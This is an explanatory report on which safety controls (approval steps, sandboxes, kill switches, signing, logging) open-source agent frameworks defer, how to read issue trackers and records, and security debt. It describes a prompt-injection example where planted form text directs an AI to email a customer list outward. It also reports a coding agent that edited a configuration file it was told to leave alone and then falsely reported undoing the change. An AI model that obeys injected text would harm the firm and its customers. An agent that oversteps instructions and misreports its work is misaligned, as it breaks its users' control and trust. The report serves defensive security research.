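# Which Safety Controls Open-Source Agent Frameworks Defer, and Why

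## Agent frameworks, their safety controls and their public records

An agent framework is a software library or runtime that lets a language model call tools in a loop to carry out tasks. A tool is a piece of code with a name and a description that can, for example, search the web, read a file, run a command or send an email. A language model on its own only produces text, so the framework runs any tool calls in that text.

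Many of the best-known agent frameworks are open source, so anyone can read their code and, usually, the discussions behind it. Some of those discussions concern safety controls, which are mechanisms that limit, stop, authenticate or record what an agent does. Projects build some controls early and defer others. A deferral is, roughly, a recorded decision or an unmet request that puts off a control the project has recognised as relevant. Finding a deferral requires knowing where in an agent's work the control would act, who could have added it, and which public document would show whether they did.

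### One task through the loop

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to find out why last night's sales report failed, fix it, and email the result to a colleague. The developer has given the agent three tools, which read files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and send email. The framework sends the model the request and descriptions of the tools. The model replies with a short structured message that names the file reader and gives the location of an error log. Nothing runs until the framework reads this message, finds the matching function and calls it. The framework then adds the contents of the log to the conversation and calls the model again. The model now proposes a command that reruns the report with a corrected date, and the framework runs it and returns the output. The email is sent the same way. Finally, the model replies in plain text with no tool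 call, and the framework treats that as the final answer. *Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to its own framework, the Agents SDK, describes the same cycle but also lets the model hand the task to another agent, which then continues the loop.

An approval step comes after the model proposes an action and before the framework executes it. If the model proposes sending an email, the framework holds it, shows it to a person and waits. In LangChain, one of the most widely used frameworks, the reviewer can approve, edit or reject the call. The version of OpenAI's *Running agents* on the company's developer site tells developers to treat the wait as a paused run, which later resumes from its saved state. If the reviewer refuses, OpenAI's Agents SDK sends the model a refusal message, which the developer can reword. The loop then continues, and the model may well propose something else.

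A sandbox, which acts while the tool is running, is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses code can reach. If the bookkeeper's agent runs its commands in a sandbox that holds only a copy of the reports folder, a bad command can ruin the copy and not much else. Without a sandbox, the command has the same rights as the framework's own process, which on a laptop are usually those of the logged-in user.

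The simplest way for a framework to stop an agent's loop is to cap the number of rounds. The Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds the maximum number of turns. LangChain's standard agent stops calling tools at 9,999 steps unless the developer sets another limit, and the documentation advises a lower one for production. A cap is not a kill switch, which lets an operator stop one agent, or all of them, from outside the agent's own reasoning. Strands Agents, another open-source framework, has a cancel function that comes closer. A timeout or a "Stop" button sets a signal, which the agent checks for at fixed points in the loop, so it may not stop immediately.

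Identity checks belong wherever one component sends a message to another. When the bookkeeper's request arrives, the system can check who sent it. If the agent passes work to another company's agent, each side may want proof of the other's identity. Signing provides this proof by attaching cryptographic evidence that shows who issued a message or document and that nobody has altered it since.

The frameworks also support logging, which helps someone work out afterwards how an agent came to email the wrong address but does not prevent the email. The Agents SDK traces each run unless the developer turns tracing off. The developer also decides whether the trace includes the inputs and outputs of tool calls, which may be sensitive. Strands Agents emits an event before and after every model call and tool execution, so developers can attach their own recording code.

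### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text, with no dependable way to tell them apart. For example, a customer of the bookkeeper's firm could type, in the "company name" box of an order form, a sentence telling any AI system to email the customer list to an outside address. If that sentence ends up in the error log and the log enters the conversation, the model may propose sending the email, although the bookkeeper never asked for it. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues include this kind of attacker in their threat model, someone who never talks to the agent but plants content in web pages, files or other outside resources and waits for the application to load it. They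 also consider an attacker who poses as a legitimate user and sends malicious requests directly. Stricter instructions to the model are a weak remedy because they are more text in the same stream, and LangChain's documentation states that developers have to enforce some policies in code, whatever the model does. Even without an attacker, a model that gets a tool's parameters wrong can send sensitive data to a public log, as *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in one widely used tool protocol, points out. Approval steps and sandboxes can catch both injected actions and honest mistakes because neither control depends on the model understanding what it reads.

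### Frameworks, ready-made agents and protocols

LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks in the ordinary sense that developers build with them. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoGen as an environment for agents that converse and negotiate over several turns, CrewAI as a way to organise agents into a "crew" with roles and responsibilities, and LangChain as a set of composable blocks. The category has no sharp boundary. In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, on LangChain's own blog, Chase (2025) wrote that he knew of no clear definition separating the three terms in his title. Runkle (2026), in *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph*, has since assigned one term to each of the company's packages: LangGraph is the runtime, which executes the steps and offers the most control, LangChain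 is the framework, and Deep Agents is the harness, which comes with file handling, memory and other parts already assembled. These differences matter little to the question of who can add a control, so "framework" here covers all three.

Maintainers and deployers can both add controls to an agent built this way. Maintainers, who have authority to accept changes to a project, can build a control into the library and decide whether it is on by default or opt-in, meaning it stays off until somebody enables it. The deployer, the person or organisation that runs an agent built with the framework, can add a control from outside the library. LangChain provides "middleware" for this, code that hooks into the loop at set points, and Runkle recommends it for approval steps, compliance checks and any business rule that developers should not leave to the model. OpenAI likewise presents the Agents SDK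 as the option in which the developer's application keeps control of deployment, storage and approvals. Because the code is open, a deployer can also rewrite the library, but must then maintain a private copy. The bookkeeper, who only uses the finished product, can generally do none of this.

OpenClaw is a ready-made agent that its owner installs rather than builds. It runs as a "gateway", a single program on the owner's computer or server that connects chat services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram to an AI assistant with tools. The OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit, develops it in the open. The user and the deployer are often the same person, who adds controls mostly by changing settings. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, these settings govern who may message the agent, which tools it may use and whether it must ask before running a command. The guidance assumes one trusted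 operator per gateway and advises people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways. Both the guidance and OpenClaw's *Security*, a later, reorganised page, also include network exposure, stored credentials and plugins among the things an owner can harden. The maintainers' choice of defaults probably matters more in a product like this than in a library, because many owners will never open the settings file.

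A protocol is an agreed format for messages between components that different people may have written, and it contains no agent itself. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, links agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three parts: a host, which is the application the user runs; servers, which offer the tools; and clients, which the host creates, each to talk to exactly one server. The host is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. The Model Context Protocol project's draft specification states that the protocol cannot itself enforce the security principles it lists. In that draft, words such as MUST and SHOULD have formal force only in capitals, and the principle that hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool appears in lower case. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) does use capitals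 in advising that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a tool call, but SHOULD is a recommendation, and the same passage prescribes no particular interface for denying calls. MCP's maintainers can write a control into the specification, but users get it only when the people who build hosts and servers implement it.

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, does a similar job between agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent that uses A2A publishes an "agent card", which lists its skills and gives the address where it accepts work. Another agent can use the card to choose a suitable partner and send it a task. The A2A project uses a car repair shop whose mechanics are agents to illustrate how MCP and A2A divide the work. A mechanic uses MCP to raise the lift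 and query the repair manual, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a component is in stock. The repair shop can check the identity of the supplier's agent and inspect its replies, but it cannot put a sandbox or a stop button inside that agent because another organisation runs it.

### Five kinds of public record

An issue tracker is a public list of bug reports, requests and questions about a project. On GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, anyone with an account can normally open an issue, and maintainers and bystanders can reply. An issue is good evidence that someone asked for a control on a particular date, and of what the maintainers answered, if they did. It does not reliably show agreement, because silence can mean refusal, overload or that nobody read the issue. A closed issue has not necessarily been resolved, since people also close duplicates and stale discussions.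 Of the 10,813 closed issues that Liu and colleagues gathered from eight frameworks, 4,731 had an associated pull request (a proposed change to the code).

Reasons are easier to find in a design record, a public document that states a technical decision and the thinking behind it. MCP's version is the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, an author writes the proposal, a working group normally sponsors it, and the core maintainers decide at meetings held every two weeks. Core maintainers hold the second-highest of four ranks in the project, which gives membership to individuals and not to their employers. The author must record the alternatives considered and the objections raised, and must state the security implications even when there are none. "Rejected" means that the core maintainers declined the proposal, while "dormant" means only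 that no sponsor came forward within 180 days, and a sponsor can still revive it. The meaning of "accepted" varies between projects. An accepted SEP still needs its specification text, a working reference implementation and, where the behaviour is testable, a test. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, which cover one of the company's agent projects under the headings context, decision and consequences, use "accepted" for decisions that developers have already implemented. A final SEP is frozen, so it may be out of date. Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder*, itself a final SEP, carries a notice that it does not reflect later changes to the protocol.

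Maintainers also publish roadmaps, which list what they plan to work on next. A roadmap shows their priorities on the day they wrote it, not what they delivered. It can still have practical effects. For example, MCP proposals outside the roadmap's priority areas wait longer and face a higher bar. Roadmaps often use two terms from product planning. A minimum viable product, or MVP, is the smallest version of a piece of software that its makers think is worth releasing to learn from its users. Maintainers who call a control "post-MVP" are leaving it out of that first version, with or without a date for the next one. A milestone is a named target, often a release number, to which maintainers assign a group of issues. GitHub records the date when an issue moves to another milestone, so readers can see that a control was postponed from one release to the next even if nobody wrote down why.

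A changelog is the maintainers' list of what changed in each release. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences between the November 2025 and July 2026 specifications, including the removal of protocol-level sessions, and links changes to the proposals behind them. Changelogs are the best record of whether and when a control shipped. They are much less useful for showing that a control is absent, because maintainers seldom list what they left out. An entry for an opt-in control also does not show how many deployers turned it on.

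The last type of public record is the security advisory, a published notice of a vulnerability in a named piece of software. Maintainers usually write it, often after an outside researcher has reported the flaw to them privately, and many advisories carry a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An advisory from the maintainers shows that they recognised a specific flaw, but it will not cover behaviour they regard as intended. The Model Context Protocol project keeps a list of intentional behaviours that it does not count as vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection that do not also show a bypass of a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. A control that a project never built may therefore never lead to an advisory. Developers also fix some vulnerabilities silently, leaving an issue as the only public trace, so Shen and colleagues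 searched issue trackers as well as the CVE catalogue and GitHub's advisories.

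## What counts as a deferred control, and how the records show it

A project defers a safety control when it has recognised the control as relevant but ships its software without it. Both conditions need evidence, with dates to show how long the deferral lasts.

Recognition is usually the harder condition to establish. Maintainers show that they have recognised a control when they reply "good idea, after version 1" to an issue, assign the issue to a milestone, add the control to a roadmap or describe it in a design record. An issue opened by someone outside the project doesn't show that the maintainers recognised the control, so unanswered requests should be counted separately from deferrals.

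The other condition is a release that people could run and to which the control would have applied. If a project has released nothing, the controls on its to-do list don't count as deferred. Similarly, a missing approval step for emails matters little if the agent can't send email.

A control counts as deferred whatever the maintainer's reason, whether they ran out of time before a release or worried about annoying users.

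### Six histories that resemble deferral

If the bookkeeper's agent sends emails without asking anyone because the framework has no working approval step, the developers may have deferred that control, but there are other possible reasons.

If the maintainers never considered approvals, the tracker, roadmap and design records won't mention them. The records would look the same if the maintainers had discussed approvals only in a private chat, so "never considered" is always a guess.

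Maintainers may also have considered a control and rejected it, which means they decided not to build it rather than to postpone it. The Model Context Protocol makes a similar distinction with its labels "rejected" and "dormant", but ordinary issue threads are vaguer. "This isn't a priority for us" could mean either. A workable rule is to count such a reply as a deferral only if the maintainers leave the issue open or name a condition for returning to it.

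Some maintainers think approvals belong in the application, not the framework. If they build no approval step and expect developers to add their own, they have left the control to the deployer, which does not count as deferring it. If they also promise a built-in version in a later release, that version counts as deferred.

A control can also ship but stay off by default. SynthOrg, a small framework for running simulated companies of agents, has shipped two such controls. Its *Security & Approval System* describes a policy engine that checks each action against written rules before it runs, and a signed audit log in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before. When first turned on, the policy engine only logs its verdicts, and the deployer must change a second setting before it blocks anything. The stated reason is that adopting the engine should not break existing work.

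Maintainers sometimes release a control as experimental, with a warning that it may change or disappear. The bookkeeper's firm could use an experimental approval step today but could not count on having it in the next release. A researcher should record the date of the first experimental release and the date of the release in which the maintainers drop the warning. If the maintainers had said they intended a stable version, the time between those dates is a deferral of that version.

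Finally, the framework may have asked before every email until a later release weakened the check, perhaps by changing the default from "ask" to "allow". Waiting time doesn't measure this change, because the wait ended when the control first shipped. The tracker will still list the original request as completed, so the evidence is more likely to be in the changelog.

One control can go through several of these states, so each label needs a date. An approval step might start as an unanswered request, be added to the roadmap, ship as experimental, and end up off by default.

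### Coding one project by hand

In research, coding means reading records and assigning each case to a category. SynthOrg is a convenient example because its author wrote down almost everything, including what the first version would leave out. The project is very small. In April 2026, about two months after the repository was created on 27 February, it had four stars (users' bookmarks) and no forks (users' copies), according to ecosyste.ms' *SynthOrg* (2026), an entry in an index of open-source software. LangChain had about 119,000 stars in the study by Liu and colleagues. SynthOrg's licence is not open source in the strict sense, because it limits production use by competitors and larger organisations until the code converts to a standard open licence. The example can show how to code a record, but it does not indicate what popular frameworks do.

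An early version of SynthOrg's design specification defines the minimum viable product as milestone 3. Its purpose is to show that a single agent can complete a real task from start to finish. The product includes a subprocess sandbox, which runs file and version-control tools in a separate, restricted process, and offers a stronger container as an option for running code. It also includes an orderly shutdown procedure. The specification then lists what the first product leaves out, under a heading that itself uses the word "deferred". Three of those items are safety controls, all due at milestone 7:

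- approval workflows;
- a security agent, which reviews actions before they run;
- progressive trust, in which agents earn access to more tools over time.

Until milestone 7, each agent was to keep whatever access level the deployer had given it. Another control, a sandbox based on Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), was marked "future" and had no milestone.

The author clearly recognized the need for these controls and had designed them in some detail. The design even included a rule that no agent may ever reach the higher access levels without a person's approval. The plan was somewhat inconsistent, though, because the first product was to include one policy for unanswered approval requests, waiting forever, while the approval workflows themselves were four milestones away.

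The repository's owner, Aureliolo, had written the approval workflow planned for milestone 7 by 13 March, two weeks after the repository was created. The pull request, *feat* (a common prefix for a change that adds a feature), made the engine save an agent's state when an action needed approval, wait for a person's decision and then resume. Aureliolo had 15 AI agents review the change, which may help explain how quickly the work was done. Aureliolo also edited the README to say that approval gates are implemented, and wrote that the pull request closes two issues. But Aureliolo closed the pull request without merging it, so the code did not enter the main version by that route. A researcher who relied only on the README edit and the pull request's text would wrongly record a shipping date for the workflow.

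By April, SynthOrg's README listed the security agent, progressive trust and approval timeouts among the project's capabilities. Further down, it included a statement that nobody had yet run the project end to end as a product. A later README describes the core subsystems simply as "built and tested", which readers could easily mistake for a description of the whole project.

On 18 May, Aureliolo (2026) merged another pull request, also titled *feat*, that lets agents execute tasks in the running product. It included the security agent's checks, which apply whenever the deployer has configured a model provider. CodSpeed's *fix*, a page from a benchmarking service, lists a follow-up pull request called "full governance enforcement online" as merged too.

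SynthOrg's documentation still contradicted itself in June. In its *Roadmap*, the security modules have passed their tests but no running agent uses them yet, and approvals and trust enforcement are waiting for the agent runtime. The security page from the same build describes approvals and progressive trust as working on the live runtime. The merged pull requests support the security page, so most likely nobody had updated the roadmap after 18 May. An overview page built between the May merge and the June copies also described the runtime as still in development.

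| Control | Early specification | Record by mid-2026 | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprocess sandbox | First product | Available | Not deferred |
| Security agent | Milestone 7 | Checks merged with the agent runtime on 18 May | Planned deferral, apparently avoided |
| Approval workflows | Milestone 7 | Working on the live runtime | Planned deferral, short if it happened at all |
| Progressive trust | Milestone 7 | Working on the live runtime | Planned deferral, short if it happened at all |
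| Kubernetes sandbox | "Future" | Backlog, no date | Deferred and still open |

The three milestone 7 controls are hard to code because of the second condition. Before 18 May, people could install SynthOrg, but its command for executing a task only changed the task's status and never called an agent. The approval workflow was missing, but the software could not yet do anything that needed approval. The author planned to defer the controls by four milestones but seems to have delivered them with the first working agents or soon after. Someone who read only the specification would therefore have recorded three long deferrals by mistake.

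The security page also contains two smaller deferrals that appear on neither the milestone list nor the roadmap. SynthOrg checks the integrity of its tools at startup but does not verify plugins after that, which the page lists as a gap with no date for closing it. Deployers can now choose how the system rates an action's risk when an approval request times out, but two other parts of the system still use a fixed rating "for now". A search for words such as "roadmap" or "postponed" can easily miss small notes like these.

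A control may also need more work after it ships. CodSpeed's *Performance History*, which covers SynthOrg up to release 0.9.5, includes a later change to how the engine handles approvals. When a model requests several tool calls at once and one needs approval, the engine now withholds the remaining calls until a person decides, which implies that it could previously have run them without waiting. A shipping date therefore shows when a control became available, but the control may not have worked properly until later.

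### What the large studies counted

This way of coding issues is too slow for thousands of them, so mining studies download records in bulk, filter them automatically and classify what remains. Four such studies cover agent software. They are useful for other purposes, but their samples leave out most of the records needed to count deferrals.

Liu and colleagues collected 42,267 commits (saved changes to the code) from eight multi-agent systems and used a language model trained on commit messages to sort the commits by purpose. About 40.8% were perfective, meaning they improved or extended the software, 27.4% were corrective, meaning they fixed defects, and 24.3% adapted the software to changed requirements. Liu and colleagues conclude that these projects put new features ahead of repairs. The percentages can't be used to count safety controls, or to conclude that the projects put features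 ahead of safety, because safety controls are spread across all the categories. A commit that adds an approval step extends the software, so it would probably count as perfective, just like one that adds support for a new model. A commit that closes a hole in a sandbox would count as corrective.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues found that 22% of the issues they examined concerned bugs, 14% infrastructure and 10% coordination between agents. Because they wanted issues that had led to code changes, they kept only the 4,731 closed issues with a linked pull request. A deferred control, by contrast, tends to leave an issue that is still open or that someone closed without changing any code. The filter also affected the projects unequally, keeping 709 of AutoGen's 750 closed issues but only 4 of the 274 from SuperAGI, an agent toolkit whose developers were busiest in 2023.

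*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines 944 closed issues, filtered from 22,848 across 21 projects. The most common problems were in orchestration and execution, or getting several agents to carry out a task together. The sample excludes open requests and issues that concerned only a single agent. The second exclusion probably removes many requests for controls, since a sandbox is as useful for one agent as for several. The researchers also required each project to have at least 3,000 stars, which ruled out projects like SynthOrg.

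They also found that issue labels were too general to rely on. One AutoGen issue about orchestration, for instance, was labeled only "bug". A researcher looking for deferred controls would therefore have to read the text of the issues. Rehman and colleagues show that a language model can do much of the first reading. Their automatic filter agreed with human readers on 452 of 500 test issues.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the study closest to safety. It started with 16,586 issues from 13 repositories for coding models and tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues to keep, leaving 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as real safety failures. They rated 326 of these as high or critical severity. In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration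 file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then reported undoing a change that was still there.

An approval step for file edits might have caught that error. The dataset describes the failure, its contributing factors and its severity, but not whether anyone had previously asked for such a step. The human readers removed "feature requests framed as safety concerns" along with setup errors and harmless bugs, which was sensible for a study of harm that had already occurred. But if a user had written, a month before the failure, that the tool ought to ask before editing configuration files, the readers would have removed that issue too. Al Hasan and Biswas also left out six agent frameworks because most issues in those frameworks' trackers concerned tools and usage rather than failures of the underlying models.

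*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,268 bug-related posts and code samples from developers who build agents. The GitHub issues in the sample were all closed. None came from the framework makers' own repositories, because the study was about mistakes in agents, not in the underlying libraries. That part of the data therefore could not include decisions by a framework's maintainers to postpone a control.

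Neither these studies nor Shen and colleagues, who collected 221 vulnerabilities, set out to count requests for safety controls. A suitable sample would include both open and closed issues from the frameworks' own repositories and keep the feature requests. Researchers would then have to record which control each request was for and whether a maintainer had answered. Without such a sample, we cannot rank controls by how often frameworks defer them.

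### Measuring a wait that has not ended

Liu and colleagues report median resolution times from under a day to about two weeks, depending on the framework. Those figures cover only resolved issues, so they leave out any that were still open when the researchers collected the data, and slow issues are the most likely to be missing.

Suppose users have asked a framework's maintainers for six controls. Three shipped, after 3, 6 and 12 months, and the other three are still open after 8, 18 and 24 months. The median wait for the controls that shipped is 6 months, but that figure excludes half of the requests, including the two with the longest waits.

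Counting the open requests as shipped today gives six waits of 3, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 24 months, with a median of 10. That median may still be too low, because each open request will wait longer than it has so far.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles this better. It counts each open request as waiting for as long as it has been observed, without assuming when the control will ship. Moving forward in time, the calculation multiplies the share still waiting by 1 − *d*/*n* whenever a control ships, where *d* is the number of controls shipping at that point and *n* is the number of requests still under observation just before it.

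| Month | What happens | Requests under observation just before | Estimated share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One control ships | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 6 | One control ships | 5 | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
| 8 | Observation of an open request ends | 4 | 0.67 |
| 12 | One control ships | 3 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| 18 | Observation of an open request ends | 2 | 0.44 |
| 24 | Observation of an open request ends | 1 | 0.44 |

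At month 8, the share still waiting stays at 0.67 because the request that has been open for 8 months has not shipped. Nobody can know whether it will still be open at month 12, so the calculation leaves it out after month 8. The next control to ship is then one of three still waiting, rather than one of four.

The estimated median wait is 12 months, the first point at which the share of controls still waiting falls to half or less. This is twice the median for the shipped controls alone. We cannot estimate when the remaining 44% will ship, because nothing shipped after month 12.

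Six requests are also far too few for a firm conclusion. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to estimate error for this method, gives the final share still waiting a standard error of 0.22, and a rough 95% interval would run from about 1% to 88%. A real study would need dozens of requests for each type of control to show with any confidence that, for example, sandboxes take longer than approval steps.

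The method assumes that requests still open are as likely to ship as others that have waited equally long. This isn't true of rejected requests. If maintainers had rejected the 8-month request in month 8, it would have no chance of shipping unless they changed their minds. Counting it as still open would put the estimated share of controls that ship within a year at 56%, when the correct figure is three out of six, or 50%. Statisticians treat rejection as a competing outcome and calculate its share separately. A researcher therefore has to separate rejections from deferrals before measuring any waits.

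The length of a deferral also depends on which start and end dates are used. Users have been waiting since the first request, but the deferral itself starts when a maintainer first recognizes the need for the control, so it may be shorter. A control might count as shipped when a developer writes it, when a maintainer merges it, when it appears in a release or when it becomes the default. In SynthOrg, the approval workflow was written 14 days after the repository was created, and the security agent's checks reached the working runtime after 80 days. For deployers, the most meaningful end date is probably the first release with a usable control, with any later change of default dated separately.

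### How the records mislead

Many projects run a program that marks inactive issues as stale and later closes them. Nobody has decided anything about the request, and the control is still missing, so a researcher should treat the request as open unless a maintainer has explained the closure. If a stale-issue program had closed the 18-month request in month 7, and a researcher had mistaken this for shipping, the estimated median would fall from 12 months to 7.

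Duplicate issues can distort both the number of deferred controls and their dates. If five people ask for the same sandbox and the maintainers close four of the issues with a link to the fifth, the sandbox should count as one deferred control. Maintainers sometimes keep the clearest issue open instead of the oldest, which makes the wait look shorter than it was unless someone follows the links back to the first request.

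Other requests never appear in the tracker. Projects commonly ask people to report security problems privately, so that attackers do not learn about them before there is a fix. A private report may propose a missing control as the remedy for a vulnerability. If the maintainers accept it, the public may see only the advisory and the finished code, with no sign of how long the report had waited. If they decline, there may be no public record. Trackers therefore probably underrepresent the most serious requests, though nobody outside the project can count the missing ones.

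Sometimes a project's published record is empty. In June 2026, the changelog page for Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a collection of packages for controlling and auditing agents, contained only the words "Documentation coming soon." The same website listed 25 architecture decision records, on subjects such as refusing actions when a check fails and making audit logs resistant to tampering. Readers could learn why the developers had chosen those designs, but the changelog page did not show when the designs shipped. The project may still have kept a changelog file with its code or given the dates in its release notes. If not, the commit history can supply approximate dates.

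## Security debt

The dates in an issue tracker can show how long a framework lacked a control, but not what problems the delay caused or who had to deal with them. Software engineers often describe such problems as debt, but the comparison fits some missing controls better than others.

### From first-time code to security debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in 1992, when he wrote that "shipping first-time code is like going into debt". He thought a little debt could speed up development as long as the team soon rewrote the code. The interest is the time the team loses to the rough code before rewriting it. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in Communications of the ACM, extends the term beyond first-time code to shortcuts that teams take for many reasons, some of them good.

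Technical debt is hard to count because developers seldom label their shortcuts. When they do, in a comment such as "TODO: fix this properly", researchers call it self-admitted technical debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) credits Potdar and Shihab with first describing it in 2014. *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (2024) identified 201 security-related comments in a dataset of 8,812 admissions, or about 2.3%. Developers in its survey of 222 open-source practitioners said they often leave such comments to help colleagues spot weak code, but attackers can read them too. Comments that don't mention security can also appear beside insecure code. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) cites earlier work on Chromium, the open-source browser project, that linked more than 55% of the admissions there to insecure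 C code.

*Managing Security in Software* (Rindell, Bernsmed and Jaatun, 2019) defines security debt as technical debt that contains a security risk. Managers see what security work costs but have trouble seeing its long-term benefits, and Rindell and colleagues hoped that the language of debt would make those benefits easier to discuss. They looked for security debt in requirements, architecture, code and testing. A missing approval step, for example, could be a gap in the requirements if nobody asked for one, or in the architecture if the agent loop cannot pause.

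Later writers have used the term in different ways. In *Security Debt*, Martinez, Quintano and colleagues (2021) reviewed 22 publications and concluded that a team incurs security debt when its solutions, intentionally or not, fall short of the security the system will need in operation. Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood (2025) interviewed 22 software practitioners for *Security Debt in Practice* and use the term for vulnerabilities that nobody has addressed. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025) calls software security debt "not a well-defined concept". In this report, it means security work that somebody left undone, knowingly or not, and that has consequences later. Deferred controls are the security debt that a project knows about.

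### Principal, interest and repayment

If the framework behind the bookkeeper's agent has no approval step for emails, the principal is the work of adding one. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) defines principal as the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and interest as the additional effort needed to close it. Approvals tend to get harder to add because once other developers have built on a loop that runs every tool call immediately, the maintainers must make it pause and resume without breaking those developers' code.

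A missing control also creates a risk, which Martinez and colleagues treat as the real interest on security debt. This risk leads to harm mainly when an attacker exploits the gap, and if nobody ever does, this part of the debt causes none.

The expected cost of waiting *t* months can be written as

(*C*ₜ − *C*₀) + *N* × *p* × *L* × *t*

where *C*₀ is the cost of building the control now, *C*ₜ is the cost of building it later, *N* is the number of deployers, *p* is each deployer's monthly chance of a loss that the control would have prevented, and *L* is the average size of that loss. Suppose an approval step costs $8,000 to build today and $12,000 in six months. If 1,000 deployers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of losing $5,000, the expected losses are $5,000 a month. Waiting six months then costs $4,000 in extra work and $30,000 in expected losses. These figures are invented, and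 for real frameworks *p* is usually unknown. The average also hides the possibility of a very bad month, because an attacker who finds an injection that works on one deployer can try it on all the others.

Maintainers repay the principal by shipping a control that works, but deployers remain exposed until they upgrade and, if the control is opt-in, turn it on. Martinez and colleagues add that repayment can require changes to processes as well as code. For example, an approval step does little for the bookkeeper's firm if nobody there has time to read the requests.

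### Vulnerabilities, accepted risks and missing features

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. If a bug in an agent's file reader lets the agent open files outside its permitted folder, the software is vulnerable from the day it ships, even if no one has noticed. A missing approval step may be intended behaviour, in which case it is security debt but not a vulnerability.

A gap is an accepted risk when someone with the authority to decide has examined it and chosen to live with it, so no further work is due. An employer might accept running an agent without a sandbox on a spare laptop that holds no customer data. The code would look the same if the employer had merely postponed the sandbox, so a reviewer needs a record of the decision to tell the two apart. If the record says "We accept this until the June release," the decision is a deferral, because the work is still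 due.

A University of Oslo lecture defines security debt as design or implementation solutions that hinder, or could hinder, "the achievement of a system's security goal". Many missing features are unrelated to security, so they don't count. For example, an agent's lack of support for sending attachments isn't security debt, but sending them without any check might be.

### 221 vulnerabilities in 50 applications

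Shen and colleagues provide the most detailed counts of how developers of agent software respond to reported flaws. They counted vulnerabilities and used the word "debt" only in their title.

The researchers searched GitHub for "llm agent", took the 100 projects with the most stars and added projects from two curated lists. They removed duplicates, projects with fewer than 1,000 stars and projects that weren't agent applications, which left 123, and studied the 50 with the most stars. The sample includes frameworks such as LangChain and MetaGPT because the researchers used "application" loosely. They searched the projects' issue trackers for words such as "security" and "vulnerability" and discarded irrelevant results by hand.

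The study labelled each of the 221 vulnerabilities by type, root cause, developers' reaction and remedy, including how long the remedy took and whether it worked. The most common types were code injection (48), path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside a permitted folder (39), and faulty authentication or authorisation (35). The average severity was 7.89 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. Exploiting 82 of the vulnerabilities necessarily involved a component that ordinary software lacks, such as the model or its prompts. The most common root cause, with 52 cases, was passing the model's output to a tool without proper filtering.

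Developers mitigated 133 of the vulnerabilities within 60 days and another 26 later. They had not mitigated the other 62 when the study was done. In 52 of those cases, they had ignored the report or disputed that the flaw was valid. In the other 10, they acknowledged a risk but took no action, and some explained why in comments. These 10 come closest to deferrals because there is evidence that the developers recognised the problem.

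Developers took a median of 11 days to mitigate the vulnerabilities they fixed, and at most 209. As with the resolution times of ordinary issues, this median excludes cases that are still open. If the 62 open cases all take longer than 11 days, the median for all 221 will be between 11 and 50 days. That median is the 111th case, which would fall at most about 70% of the way through the 159 mitigated cases, and three-quarters of those took 50 days or less.

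| Remedy | What the developers did | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Blocked unsafe input, or allowed only input on a list | 93 |
| Safer implementation | Rewrote the risky code | 34 |
| Warning | Told users about the risk in the code, the documentation or the running program | 25 |
| Removal | Deleted the risky feature | 13 |
| Experimental package | Moved the risky code to a package whose security they disclaimed | 12 |
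| Isolated environment | Ran the risky function in a container or similar enclosure | 2 |

The counts add up to 179 because developers sometimes used more than one remedy for the same flaw.

Of the 159 attempted fixes, 43 left the flaw exploitable. Another 12 worked only if the deployer configured the software correctly. In 17 of the 43 failures, the developers relied entirely on a warning or a move to an experimental package, neither of which stops an attack. In another 24, they wrote a filter that attackers could get around.

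A fast response therefore does not mean that the developers have removed the security debt. Shen and colleagues do not report how many of the 133 fast fixes worked, but their totals give a range. At least 90 worked, even if all 43 failed fixes were among the fast ones. At most 116 worked, because that is the total number of working fixes, including those that depend on configuration. So between 41% and 52% of the 221 vulnerabilities received a working fix within 60 days.

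### Why only two fixes used isolation

Developers rarely responded to a vulnerability report by isolating the risky code. They added 93 filters and 2 isolated environments, though this gap doesn't necessarily mean that they neglect sandboxing. Shen and colleagues attribute the popularity of filtering to how little work it takes, since a developer can often add a few checks without changing much else.

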